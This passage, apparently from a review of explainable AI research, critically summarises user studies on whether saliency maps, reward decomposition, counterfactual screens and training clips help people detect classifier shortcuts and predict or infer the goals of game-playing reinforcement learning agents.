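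The researchers planted faults in all but one of the classifiers. To create a shortcut, they gave each breed its own background in the training images, with beagles in a canyon and Great Pyrenees in snow. Participants judged this classifier on images with the same backgrounds, so it could identify the breeds from the backgrounds alone. The table gives the mean ratings for three attribution methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

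| Attribution method | Sound classifier | Classifier with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People were much less willing to recommend selling the flawed classifier than the sound one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but with integrated gradients they rated the flawed one slightly higher. Most participants said the flawed classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended selling it.

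People rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly. One was trained on random labels, another had lost the weights of its final layer, and a third was tested on breeds that weren't in its training data. Each time, people judged the classifier mainly by its wrong predictions and rarely by the maps. Looking for wrong predictions can't catch a classifier or an agent that performs well for the wrong reason.

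Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using attributions. This seems a little too harsh in the case of the background shortcut, given the first two rows of the table. But the experiment can't show that the maps caused the lower ratings, because every participant saw maps, and people may find a row of beagles in a canyon suspicious even without a map.

### When nobody mentions the flaw

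Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison group in a larger experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told only one group beforehand that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5.

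Some saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw no explanation. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that someone has defined with example images. A further set of participants saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Not warned, sound classifier | Not warned, shortcut | Warned, sound classifier | Warned, shortcut |
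|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people did not reject the flawed classifier, whichever explanation they saw. People who saw the maps gave it a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. A warning did not lower the median for people with maps. The median fell below 3 only when people had both a warning and concept scores, and concept scores require someone to have thought of the concept first.

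The same paper tested the explanation methods without participants, which helps explain these ratings. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and in some training sets they added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. They counted a classifier as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They then compared its maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical.

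On X-rays with the tag, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method. So an engineer who suspects the tag can check by generating an explanation of the "pre-puberty" score for an X-ray that has one. When the shortcut was a slight blur in the background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, and a map would not have confirmed even a correct suspicion.

A saliency map can't reveal the tag to an engineer who happens to look at X-rays without it, because the map can only highlight what is in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images. When it misclassified a test image without the patch, the saliency map didn't show why. The paper's method traces the error back to pixels in the training images, where the patch does appear.

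Game agents may be easier to inspect in this respect. A scoreboard or a row of hint pixels is always on the screen, so anyone who looks at a few maps has a chance to notice it. Cues that appear only in rare situations are more like the hospital tag.

Maps can also raise false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to X-rays for a classifier that did not use it, the similarity of its maps to the tag-only map was still between 0.46 and 0.61. A map may highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the classifier uses it. In experiments with watermarks and image lightness, *Feature salience* (2026) similarly found that explanations depend more on how prominent a feature is than on how informative it is for the task. An engineer who rejects every classifier with a bright tag on its map would therefore reject some good ones.

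A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), scored explanation methods differently and argued that some of them may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. The X-ray results give this some support. On images without the tag, most methods' maps for the flawed and sound classifiers had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the shortcut had changed the maps even when the tag was absent. But someone inspecting a single classifier has no sound version to compare it with, and would have to recognise from one map that something was wrong.

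### The opponent's paddle

Planted flaws are convenient because the experimenter knows the right answer, but they tend to look out of place. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw that nobody had planted in agents that play Pong. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. An agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball.

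Saliency maps of standard agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is what a sensible player would watch. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

They discovered the flaw by building a different kind of agent. It first extracts objects and the relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two paddles, and then chooses a move with a decision tree that people can read. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. After they removed the opponent from this agent's input and retrained it, the agent could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent.

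A viewer would have had no reason to object to the original maps, because the opponent's paddle does matter in Pong. The agent's mistake was in how it used information about the paddle. In Breakout, the hint pixels gave the students a clue because nothing at the top of the screen should matter.

The flaw can also be something the agent overlooks. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) includes a Space Invaders agent that can't see its own laser cannon. The explanations are counterfactual screens, which are versions of the real screen altered to make the agent choose a different move. The cannon sometimes moved in the altered screens for a normal agent, but it stayed in the same place in those for the flawed agent, even when they were meant to produce the opposite move. To find the flaw, a viewer has to notice that the cannon never moves across several examples.

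*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tested whether non-experts could tell which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed, a task similar to the one in the Breakout survey. Everyone saw both agents with and without explanations. A separate group saw explanations from a simpler method, so the experiment could also compare two kinds of explanation.

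### Comparing many examples

People may find flaws just as well by looking at more of the system's ordinary behaviour. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify which image attributes a classifier relied on. People who only compared images and the classifier's predictions did better than those who saw concept-based explanations. Those who saw counterfactual images did about as well overall as those who made the simple comparison, though they identified some attributes more accurately. The Breakout survey didn't test an equivalent, such as showing people extra clips in which the hint pixels were wrong or missing.

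But more information is not always better. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) studied 83 people who saw a model's decisions about bar exam candidates, with varying amounts of added detail such as accuracy statistics. The researchers looked at whether people noticed on their own that the model discriminated by race or gender. The researchers concluded that the added detail unjustifiably increased support for the model.

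Researchers still typically interpret a game agent's strategy by looking at a few saliency maps from one trained agent, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The paper proposes measuring attention patterns systematically instead.

Newer methods for classifiers search automatically for suspicious patterns and leave people to judge the results. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) collect the moments that explanations mark as important in many recordings and group the sounds that recur. In one test, this revealed that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause.

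*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses a classifier's mistakes to find its shortcuts. The method breaks the network's internal activity into concepts and calculates how each would have to change to correct an error. Suppose a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows. The calculation would increase the grass concept to correct a missed cow on a beach, and decrease it to correct a horse in a meadow that the classifier called a cow. Concepts for actual features of cows show much less of this asymmetry. The method doesn't need labels for the shortcut, but it needs images that the classifier gets wrong. The overfit Breakout agent would have provided few such errors because the hint pixels were in every frame.

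## Predicting Pac-Man's next move and goal from a saliency map

People can find a planted flaw in an agent without being able to predict its next move. Iyer and colleagues tested prediction directly by stopping clips of Ms. Pac-Man just before a decision and asking people which way the agent would go.

### Matching maps to play

The 40 participants, from the University of Pittsburgh, began with an easier task. They watched a five-second clip twice, looked at three frames of object saliency maps and judged whether the maps came from that clip. The maps matched the clip in half of the 20 trials. In the other half, they came from another clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants couldn't tell from location alone.

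People were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. Iyer and colleagues also scored each trial by the share of people who said "match", and a matching trial scored higher than a non-matching one about 81% of the time. Pooled answers are usually more accurate than a typical person's, so the 81% is evidence that the maps contain information about the clip, not that one viewer can read them reliably.

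For the prediction task, half the participants saw the last three frames of a new clip as screenshots and half saw them as object saliency maps. The two groups did about equally well. Individual scores varied enough that the true average effect of the maps could be anywhere from roughly 6 points worse to 9 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

The maps also replaced the screenshots instead of being overlaid on them. People in the map group could see which objects raised or lowered the value of the move, but they couldn't see the walls or easily tell what each object was, so they had to remember those things from the clip. A practical tool would probably show the screenshot and map together, but nobody in the experiment saw them that way. The experiment therefore found that a map was about as useful as the screenshot it replaced, but didn't test how much a map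 helps when shown with the screenshot.

### The cherry on the left

The averages also hide large differences between scenes. A test of whether the gap between the groups varied from scene to scene was significant (p = 0.005). The screenshot group did better in test 2, and the map group did better in tests 3 and 9, but these single-scene results are less certain. A strict correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005, and the smallest was 0.007.

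In test 9, Pac-Man is moving down and can either continue towards some pellets or turn left towards a cherry. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted a left turn, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down, and they circled the pellets, which were dark on the map.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a theory that fits this scene well. People start by assuming that the AI will decide as they would. They then compare the saliency map with the maps they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible answer, and shift towards the answer whose map is more similar. For an input x, a map e and a possible answer c, the theory gives

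P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

where P(c | x) is what people would predict without a map, and λ sets how heavily a mismatch counts. In the cherry scene, the screenshot group favoured left by 3 to 1. If everyone in the map group chose either left or down, they favoured down by 3 to 2. To move people that far, the map would have to look 4.5 times as typical of an agent going for the pellets as of one going for the cherry.

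Yang and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier, not an agent. People saw 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had mislabeled, and guessed which of two labels it had given each one. Without saliency maps, they guessed the true label 73% of the time. Maps raised the share of correct predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the classifier was right. On 33 of the photographs, people predicted less accurately with the map than without it.

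On this account, a map is useful mainly when the agent does something the viewer wouldn't. Iyer's average may therefore combine a few scenes like the cherry with others where the agent played as a person would and the map added little. Iyer and colleagues suggest testing the maps in situations that people misjudge from the screen. This would be informative, but an operator watching live play doesn't know in advance which situations those are.

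### Scoring what matters to the choice

Object scores have a weakness, illustrated earlier by the invented pellet screen: an object can raise the value of every move without affecting which one the agent chooses. To address this, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) in *Explain Your Move*.

Puri and colleagues' main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but it gets a high object score because losing a queen makes every move worse. The white knight guards the square the bishop moves to, so removing the knight ruins this move in particular. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different move better without making the bishop move any worse. They want a saliency map to highlight the knight but not the queen or the pawn.

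SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summing over all available moves b

It then removes an object and measures how much the chosen move's share falls:

Δp = P(s, a) − P(s without the object, a)

If every move loses the same amount of value, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. This takes care of the queen. For the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen move, recalculates the shares of the other moves and measures how much removing the object changes them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when nothing changes. The final score combines the two:

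K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low whenever either of them is low.

On the invented screen, "left" has a Q-value of 5.0 and "right" 4.5. Removing the pellet lowers these values to 2.0 and 1.5. The share of "left" stays at 0.62, so the pellet's SARFA score is 0, although its object score was the highest on the screen. Removing the ghost raises the Q-values to 6.5 and 7.0, and the share of "left" falls to 0.38. With two moves there is only one alternative, so D is 0, K is 1 and the ghost scores 0.39. SARFA therefore correctly identifies the ghost as the reason for going left.

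The adjustment for other moves is harder to defend if the aim is to anticipate the agent. Suppose three moves are worth 5, 4 and 4, and removing an object raises one of the 4s to 6. The agent would switch to that move, so the object decided the choice, and an operator would want to know about it. But SARFA gives the object 0.46, slightly less than the 0.50 it would get if K were 1, because the object affects an alternative.

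Huber and colleagues tested how well saliency maps from SARFA and four other methods match what drives Atari agents. They covered the whole screen, uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels each map marked as most important, and recorded how quickly the agent's output recovered. When they covered the screen with black, SARFA was best in three of the four games at finding what made the chosen move better than the alternatives. In Pac-Man, simple occlusion was much better at finding what made the situation valuable. These rankings changed a lot when they covered the screen with random noise instead. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the game score, while maps from all the other methods regularly did.

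### Solving chess puzzles with a map

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 experienced players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a saliency map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus's method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer's method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

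Players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than without a map, and solved them faster. They did worse with the other two methods than with no map. According to the paper's figures, people using maps from Iyer's method solved less than half as many puzzles as they did without a map, although the text describes those maps as marginally better than none.

This is good evidence that highlighting the right pieces helps people find a strong move, but much weaker evidence that SARFA helps them predict an agent. The map explains the move Stockfish chose, which in a puzzle with one correct answer is almost certainly the solution, so it works as a hint. A player who sees the knight and the trapped queen highlighted can use their knowledge of chess to work out the move, without learning anything about how Stockfish decides. Gyevnar and Towers accordingly classify the study as one in which people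 complete a task with an assistant's help.

In a puzzle, finding the best move also predicts what a very strong program will play. This no longer holds when the agent makes mistakes or has an unusual goal, which is when a supervisor most needs to predict it. Hase and Bansal's design, which provides explanations during study but not during the test, would measure prediction better. Iyer's prediction task has a milder version of the same problem, because its maps also explained the move that people were trying to predict. Even with that advantage, the map group did no better on average.

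### Four Pac-Man agents with different goals

An agent trained to survive and one trained to eat pellets may both turn left at the same junction, so someone can predict the turn without knowing which agent is playing. Towers and colleagues tested goal prediction with four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each trained for 10 million steps on its own reward. The first got a point for every pellet. The second got points for eating energy pills, which make ghosts edible for a while, and for eating the ghosts. The third got half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so it did best by dying quickly.

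The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each question presented a game screen and an explanation of one agent's decision, and people picked that agent's goal from the four descriptions. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, in random order:

- a video of what the agent did from a similar screen during its training
- a graph and written summary of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps
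- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map.

The reward forecasts build on a method from *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024), which splits a Q-value into the rewards expected at each step. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes have similar Q-values, 3.26 and 3.52, but the values at each step differ: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for the upward route, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for the downward one. The agent's network needs some retraining to produce these separate values, which still add up to the Q-value.

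The table gives the results for the 400 answers with each kind of explanation. "Confident" includes "very confident". People rated their understanding from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clips | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
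| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so if 100 people guessed on four questions, about 68 would get at least one right and about 5 would get three or more. With SARFA maps, 67 got at least one right and 5 got three or more, which is no better than guessing by this measure.

People identified every goal clearly more often than chance only when they saw the training clips. Even then, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that hunted ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate pellets. People mistook the pellet eater for the ghost hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The clips show what the agent does but not which inputs influenced it. The study had no group that watched ordinary clips of play, so it can't show whether choosing clips from similar situations makes a difference.

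With expected rewards, people identified the agent's goal more often than chance, largely because of one goal. They recognised the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one expecting negative rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. With descriptions of the next action, people did well only on the agent that was trying to survive, at 46.5%. But they chose "survive" for 36% of all their answers, so some of that success came from favouring that answer.

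### Wrong answers and misplaced confidence

With the SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often mistook the pellet eater for the ghost hunter, the ghost hunter for the survivor, the survivor for the ghost hunter, and the agent trying to die for the pellet eater. Towers and colleagues suggest that viewers consistently match the map to the wrong goal because the parts of the screen they think matter for a goal differ from the parts the networks use. Yang's theory would predict this, since people who ask which goal would make them look at the highlighted area will be wrong whenever the agent uses that area differently.

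The maps clearly failed to help people identify the agents' goals, but the evidence that they consistently misled people is weaker than it seems. If everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time. The most striking case is the agent trying to die, which 37 of 100 answers identified as the pellet eater. Random guessing would give any particular wrong answer a count that high only about 0.5% of the time, but with twelve wrong combinations of agent and answer, the chance that at least one would reach it is roughly 6%.

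People were often confident in wrong answers. Nearly half of the answers with SARFA maps were confident, but only 24% of those were right. With next-action descriptions, only 20.8% of the 48 very confident answers were right. Confidence was a better guide with the training clips, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones. The exception was the five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were correct.

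Ratings of whole explanations were no better as a guide to accuracy. People felt they understood next-action descriptions almost as well as training clips, but identified far fewer goals with the descriptions. They gave the lowest ratings to expected rewards, which came second in accuracy. A designer using these ratings would have picked the best of the four explanations but might have discarded the second best. Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how many goals they identified with it. However, four questions per explanation measure a person's ability only crudely, so the study could have missed a modest correlation.

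The researchers list other weaknesses: some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, the survey had no attention checks, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. These problems probably lowered accuracy overall, but they don't easily explain the gap between the clips and the maps, because the same people used both.

### Whether one map could reveal a goal

Unsurprisingly, SARFA did not do well on this test. It may highlight a ghost whether the agent flees ghosts, hunts them or tries to be killed by one, because the ghost can be the reason for the move in each case. SARFA's score doesn't distinguish approaching a ghost from avoiding it. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of single decisions give no direct insight into general behaviour.

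SARFA also discards some of the information that bears on goals. On the invented screen, the pellet added 3.0 to the value of both moves, which strongly suggests that the agent is pursuing pellets. Its SARFA score was still zero, because SARFA is designed to explain why the agent chose left over right, and the pellet didn't favor either move. Someone trying to work out the agent's goal would look at the pellet first.

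Giving each object a positive or negative score might work better, because a nearby ghost should lower the value of the situation for an agent trying to survive and raise it for one trying to die. Towers and colleagues didn't include such scores, so their result doesn't rule out all saliency maps for this purpose. The result is still relevant in practice, because Atrey's review found that researchers have often inferred agents' strategies from saliency maps.

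Counterfactual screens are another option, because they show what would have to change for the agent to act differently. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people studied three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards and named the objects that mattered most to each. They saw five typical screens per agent, either alone or with altered versions. Those who saw the altered screens averaged 1.65 out of 3, compared with 0.8 for those who saw only the originals, even though the alterations changed the agent's move as intended only about half the time.

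Part of this difference may come from who remained in the study. The researchers recruited 30 people per group, then excluded seven from the group with altered screens and none from the group without them. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered screens, which could only apply to the group that had them and would have left that group more attentive.

Knowing what mattered to an agent's decisions did not help people choose between agents. The researchers also asked participants which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer, and the altered screens made no significant difference. They point out that people often expect the agent that survives longest to score the most, but an aggressive Pac-Man agent can score more by eating ghosts.

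## Saliency maps against reward bars in a strategy game

The Pac-Man experiments tested some people on the agents' next moves and others on their goals, so they can't show whether someone who is good at one is also good at the other. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people each predict an agent's move 14 times and then describe in writing how it made its decisions. One group saw saliency maps, one saw a breakdown of the rewards the agent expected, one saw both and one saw neither.

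### A game with four targets

The researchers built their own game because people watching something as complicated as StarCraft II tend to notice different events. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack one quadrant each turn. The targets include big and small forts, towns, cities and other tanks, which can be enemies or friends. The agent gains points for harming enemies and loses points when it or its friends suffer damage. When it destroys a target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ends when it dies. A big enemy fort is worth more points than a small one but does more damage, so attacking it may shorten the agent's life. The 14 decisions came from four games.

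The participants came from Oregon State University. None of them studied computer science or had taken an AI course, though 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. At each decision they saw the map, clicked on the target they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation only after answering.

In Iyer's prediction task and Puri's chess puzzles, the map explained the move that people were trying to find. In the strategy game, an explanation could improve predictions only if people learned something from it that still applied at later decisions, which is closer to what an operator needs.

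### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

Reward decomposition divides a Q-value into parts, one for each type of reward c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

This agent had separate rewards for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, six types in all. Each type had its own neural network, which estimated the reward from attacking a given target, and the agent attacked the target with the highest total. The interface drew each estimate as a bar, so there were 24 bars for the four targets.

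Here is an invented example with two targets and four of the reward types:

| Reward type | Attack the big fort | Attack the small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −40 | −45 | +5 |
| Towns or cities damaged | −30 | −40 | +10 |
| Total | 40 | 15 | +25 |

The agent attacks the big fort mainly because it expects to do more damage there, even though it expects to destroy less. A viewer could not see this from the totals alone. The viewer has to compare bars across targets, because a tall bar barely affects the choice if it is almost as tall for every target. According to Saulières, later versions of the method display only the differences between two actions, or only some of those differences.

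During training, each network updates its estimate after every move:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α (R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′))

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the agent's next move. The learning rate α was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. The agent chooses a′ using the total Q-value, and all six networks use that move in their updates. The six updates therefore add up to the ordinary update for the total Q-value, so the parts still sum to the total.

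The bars show the numbers the agent uses to choose its actions, unlike saliency scores. But they don't show what on the map produced those numbers, and someone has to divide the reward into meaningful types before training. Language models can now do some of this work. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites a reward function's code so that it returns each component separately.

The saliency maps used a form of occlusion that altered objects instead of covering them. The program turned enemies into friends, big forts into small ones, and cities into forts. It also removed tanks and changed an object's health by 30%. After each alteration, it measured how much each bar changed. It scaled the brightness by the largest values from more than 16,000 games, so viewers could compare maps from different decisions. The maps didn't show whether a bar had risen or fallen, so a bright fort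 might have made an attack look either better or worse.

### Describing the agent

After the last decision, participants described the agent's method. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers big, healthy targets. More detailed observations earned extra points, and most mistakes lost participants a few.

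People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005). The gap, estimated from the published statistics, was about 23 points, or roughly three-quarters of the standard deviation within the groups. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher on average than people who didn't (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave p = .086, which is weak evidence that they helped.

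Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to improve significantly on the control group. The significance tests support this, but they don't show that the two explanations together were better than reward bars alone, a comparison the paper doesn't report.

Some of the benefit may also have come from how the researchers introduced the bars. They told participants that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score, which nearly gives away one of the four ideas. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. This difference alone would raise the average score of people with bars by about 10 points.

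The finer observations are more interesting. The researchers' description of the bars hinted at the first one in this table, but not at the other two:

| Observation | People who made it | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent considers future turns | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It is too pessimistic about harming friends | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

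About half the participants saw each type of explanation. If reward bars made no difference, there would be only about a 0.4% chance that all eight people who noticed the pessimism had seen them. The evidence for saliency maps is much weaker, since a split of at least 10 to 5 in their favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The pessimism, which the researchers called paranoia, was a flaw left over from training. During training, the agent sometimes attacked a random target to try out different moves, and its Q-values included the points it would lose this way. By the end of training, one move in ten was random. If half the targets are friends and hitting one loses 100 points, the agent loses an average of 5 points per future turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss over a long life approaches 45 points. The random attacks stopped after training, but the networks still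 predicted these losses.

This made a long life look more dangerous than it was. It also produced large negative bars for harm to friends even when the agent was attacking an enemy. That is presumably how people noticed, though only 8 of the roughly 62 people who saw the bars mentioned it.

### Predicting the next target

The explanations had no significant effect on how well people predicted the agent. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session.

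Decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13 were easy enough that at least 75% of the control group chose the right target without any explanation. At decisions 4, 10 and 12, every group was right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than choosing randomly among the four quadrants. Someone who knew that the agent avoids friends and guessed among the three enemies would do better, so people must have shared a wrong expectation. At decisions 10 and 12, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. At decision 4, it ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friend.

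At decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload, and some participants complained of confusion. But if the four groups finished in random order at every decision, this pattern would appear at three or more of the 14 decisions about 10% of the time. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

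Scoring each prediction as right or wrong might have hidden a benefit. At the first decision, the agent's Q-values for the four targets were 31, −28, −284 and −313. Someone who picked the second-best target understood the agent better than someone who picked the worst, but both scored zero. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) reanalysed the predictions with partial credit. One measure deducted 59 points for choosing the second-best target at that decision and 344 for choosing the worst. The groups still did not differ significantly, whether the penalty depended on value (p = .87) or on rank (p = .59).

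### Where reward bars may have helped

The longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), found one kind of situation in which reward bars seemed to improve prediction. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, probably because none of its six reward types was for harming tanks. In all three decisions that involved enemy tanks, the two groups with reward bars were the most accurate.

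Those two groups would come out on top at two or three of the 14 decisions by chance, so the number of wins is unremarkable. Their wins came at the three decisions with tanks, which is more striking. It also makes sense, because the bars show which outcomes matter in the agent's decisions, and people without them tended to assume that the agent would defend its friends. But this is another pattern the researchers found afterwards, and a new experiment would have to confirm it.

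### Why better descriptions didn't bring better predictions

A description of the agent can be correct without helping anyone predict its next move. Half of the basic points in the scoring scheme were for writing that the agent acts consistently and maximises its score, but neither idea rules out any target. Knowing that the agent prefers enemies rules out friends, which many people would have assumed anyway. Only its preference for big, healthy targets helps predict which enemy it will choose, and that preference has exceptions.

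At decision 6, for example, a participant in the control group correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who saw both explanations reasoned that the agent attacks enemies with more health, and predicted the wrong target. But the second participant's reasoning describes the agent's general behavior better, and would have earned points as a description. The first participant's would have lost points, because the agent doesn't usually seek out weak targets.

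Even a precise account of the agent's values may not affect people's predictions. In the invented example, the expected damage to friendly forts is −40 for one target and −45 for the other. A participant who notices these large negative numbers has learned something true about the agent, but the difference between them accounts for only 5 of the 25 points that separate the two targets. If the two numbers were equal, they would not affect the choice.

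To predict the agent's choice, a person would have to estimate the bars for a new map, and many people tried. Those who saw only reward bars based an average of 3.5 of their 14 predictions on what they expected the next explanation to look like, such as which target would have the tallest bars. People who saw only saliency maps did this once on average. The agent's networks calculate the bars from exact health values after training on 30,000 games, so a rough guess could easily put two similar targets in the wrong order.

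The bars may also have distracted people from the map. The group with only reward bars mentioned the current state of the game in 9.1 of their 14 answers, significantly fewer than the control group's 11.6. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the screen layout may have contributed, because the bars were some distance from the map.

An engineer looking for flaws like the agent's pessimism may find a good description more useful than accurate predictions, but an operator deciding when to intervene needs the predictions.

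### The cost of more information

At every decision, people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time each explanation added on its own. They also hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though the limit was eight minutes for most decisions. People acting alongside an agent have much less time than that.

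The journal version adds that the group with both explanations could view up to four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only saliency maps had one. The extra time may therefore have come from the additional maps, not from the effort of combining two kinds of explanation. The journal version also reports that people who saw reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps (p = .007).

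Reward bars may be most useful to people who don't know the type of game. In the control group, experienced players wrote better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44), but among people with only reward bars, experience made no difference. But this is weak evidence, because only about five people in the control group lacked that experience.

Other experiments provide mixed evidence on combining explanations. In a new experiment included in the 2024 reanalysis, 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a larger version of tic-tac-toe, with up to three displays of the agent's scores. One pair of displays led to significantly worse predictions at the first of four decisions. But people who saw all three displays did about as well as people who saw none, which is hard to explain by overload alone.

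In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), combining reward bars with videos clearly helped people judge agents' priorities. The researchers trained agents to drive on a simulated highway with different priorities, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, and asked people which of two things had higher priority for an agent. Some people saw reward bars, some saw videos comparing the agent's move with what would have happened if it had taken its second choice, and some saw both. People were right 45% of the time with bars, 42% with videos and 64% with both. A second experiment gave similar results.

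One explanation in this experiment was about what the agent expected, and the other was about what would happen. The combined version also showed bars for both moves, whereas the paper describes the bars-only version as showing them only for the chosen move. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from letting people compare bars. In the second experiment, 26 of 49 people ranked the combination last, although people gave the most correct answers with it.

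### Other ways to help people learn an agent's behaviour

Reward bars alone have also worked well when people had to identify an agent's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues found this with 127 people for highway driving and 159 for Pac-Man in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). The researchers acknowledge that the bars come close to showing the answer in this task. That may not matter to an engineer who wants to know an agent's priorities, but the result gives little evidence about whether the bars help people anticipate moves.

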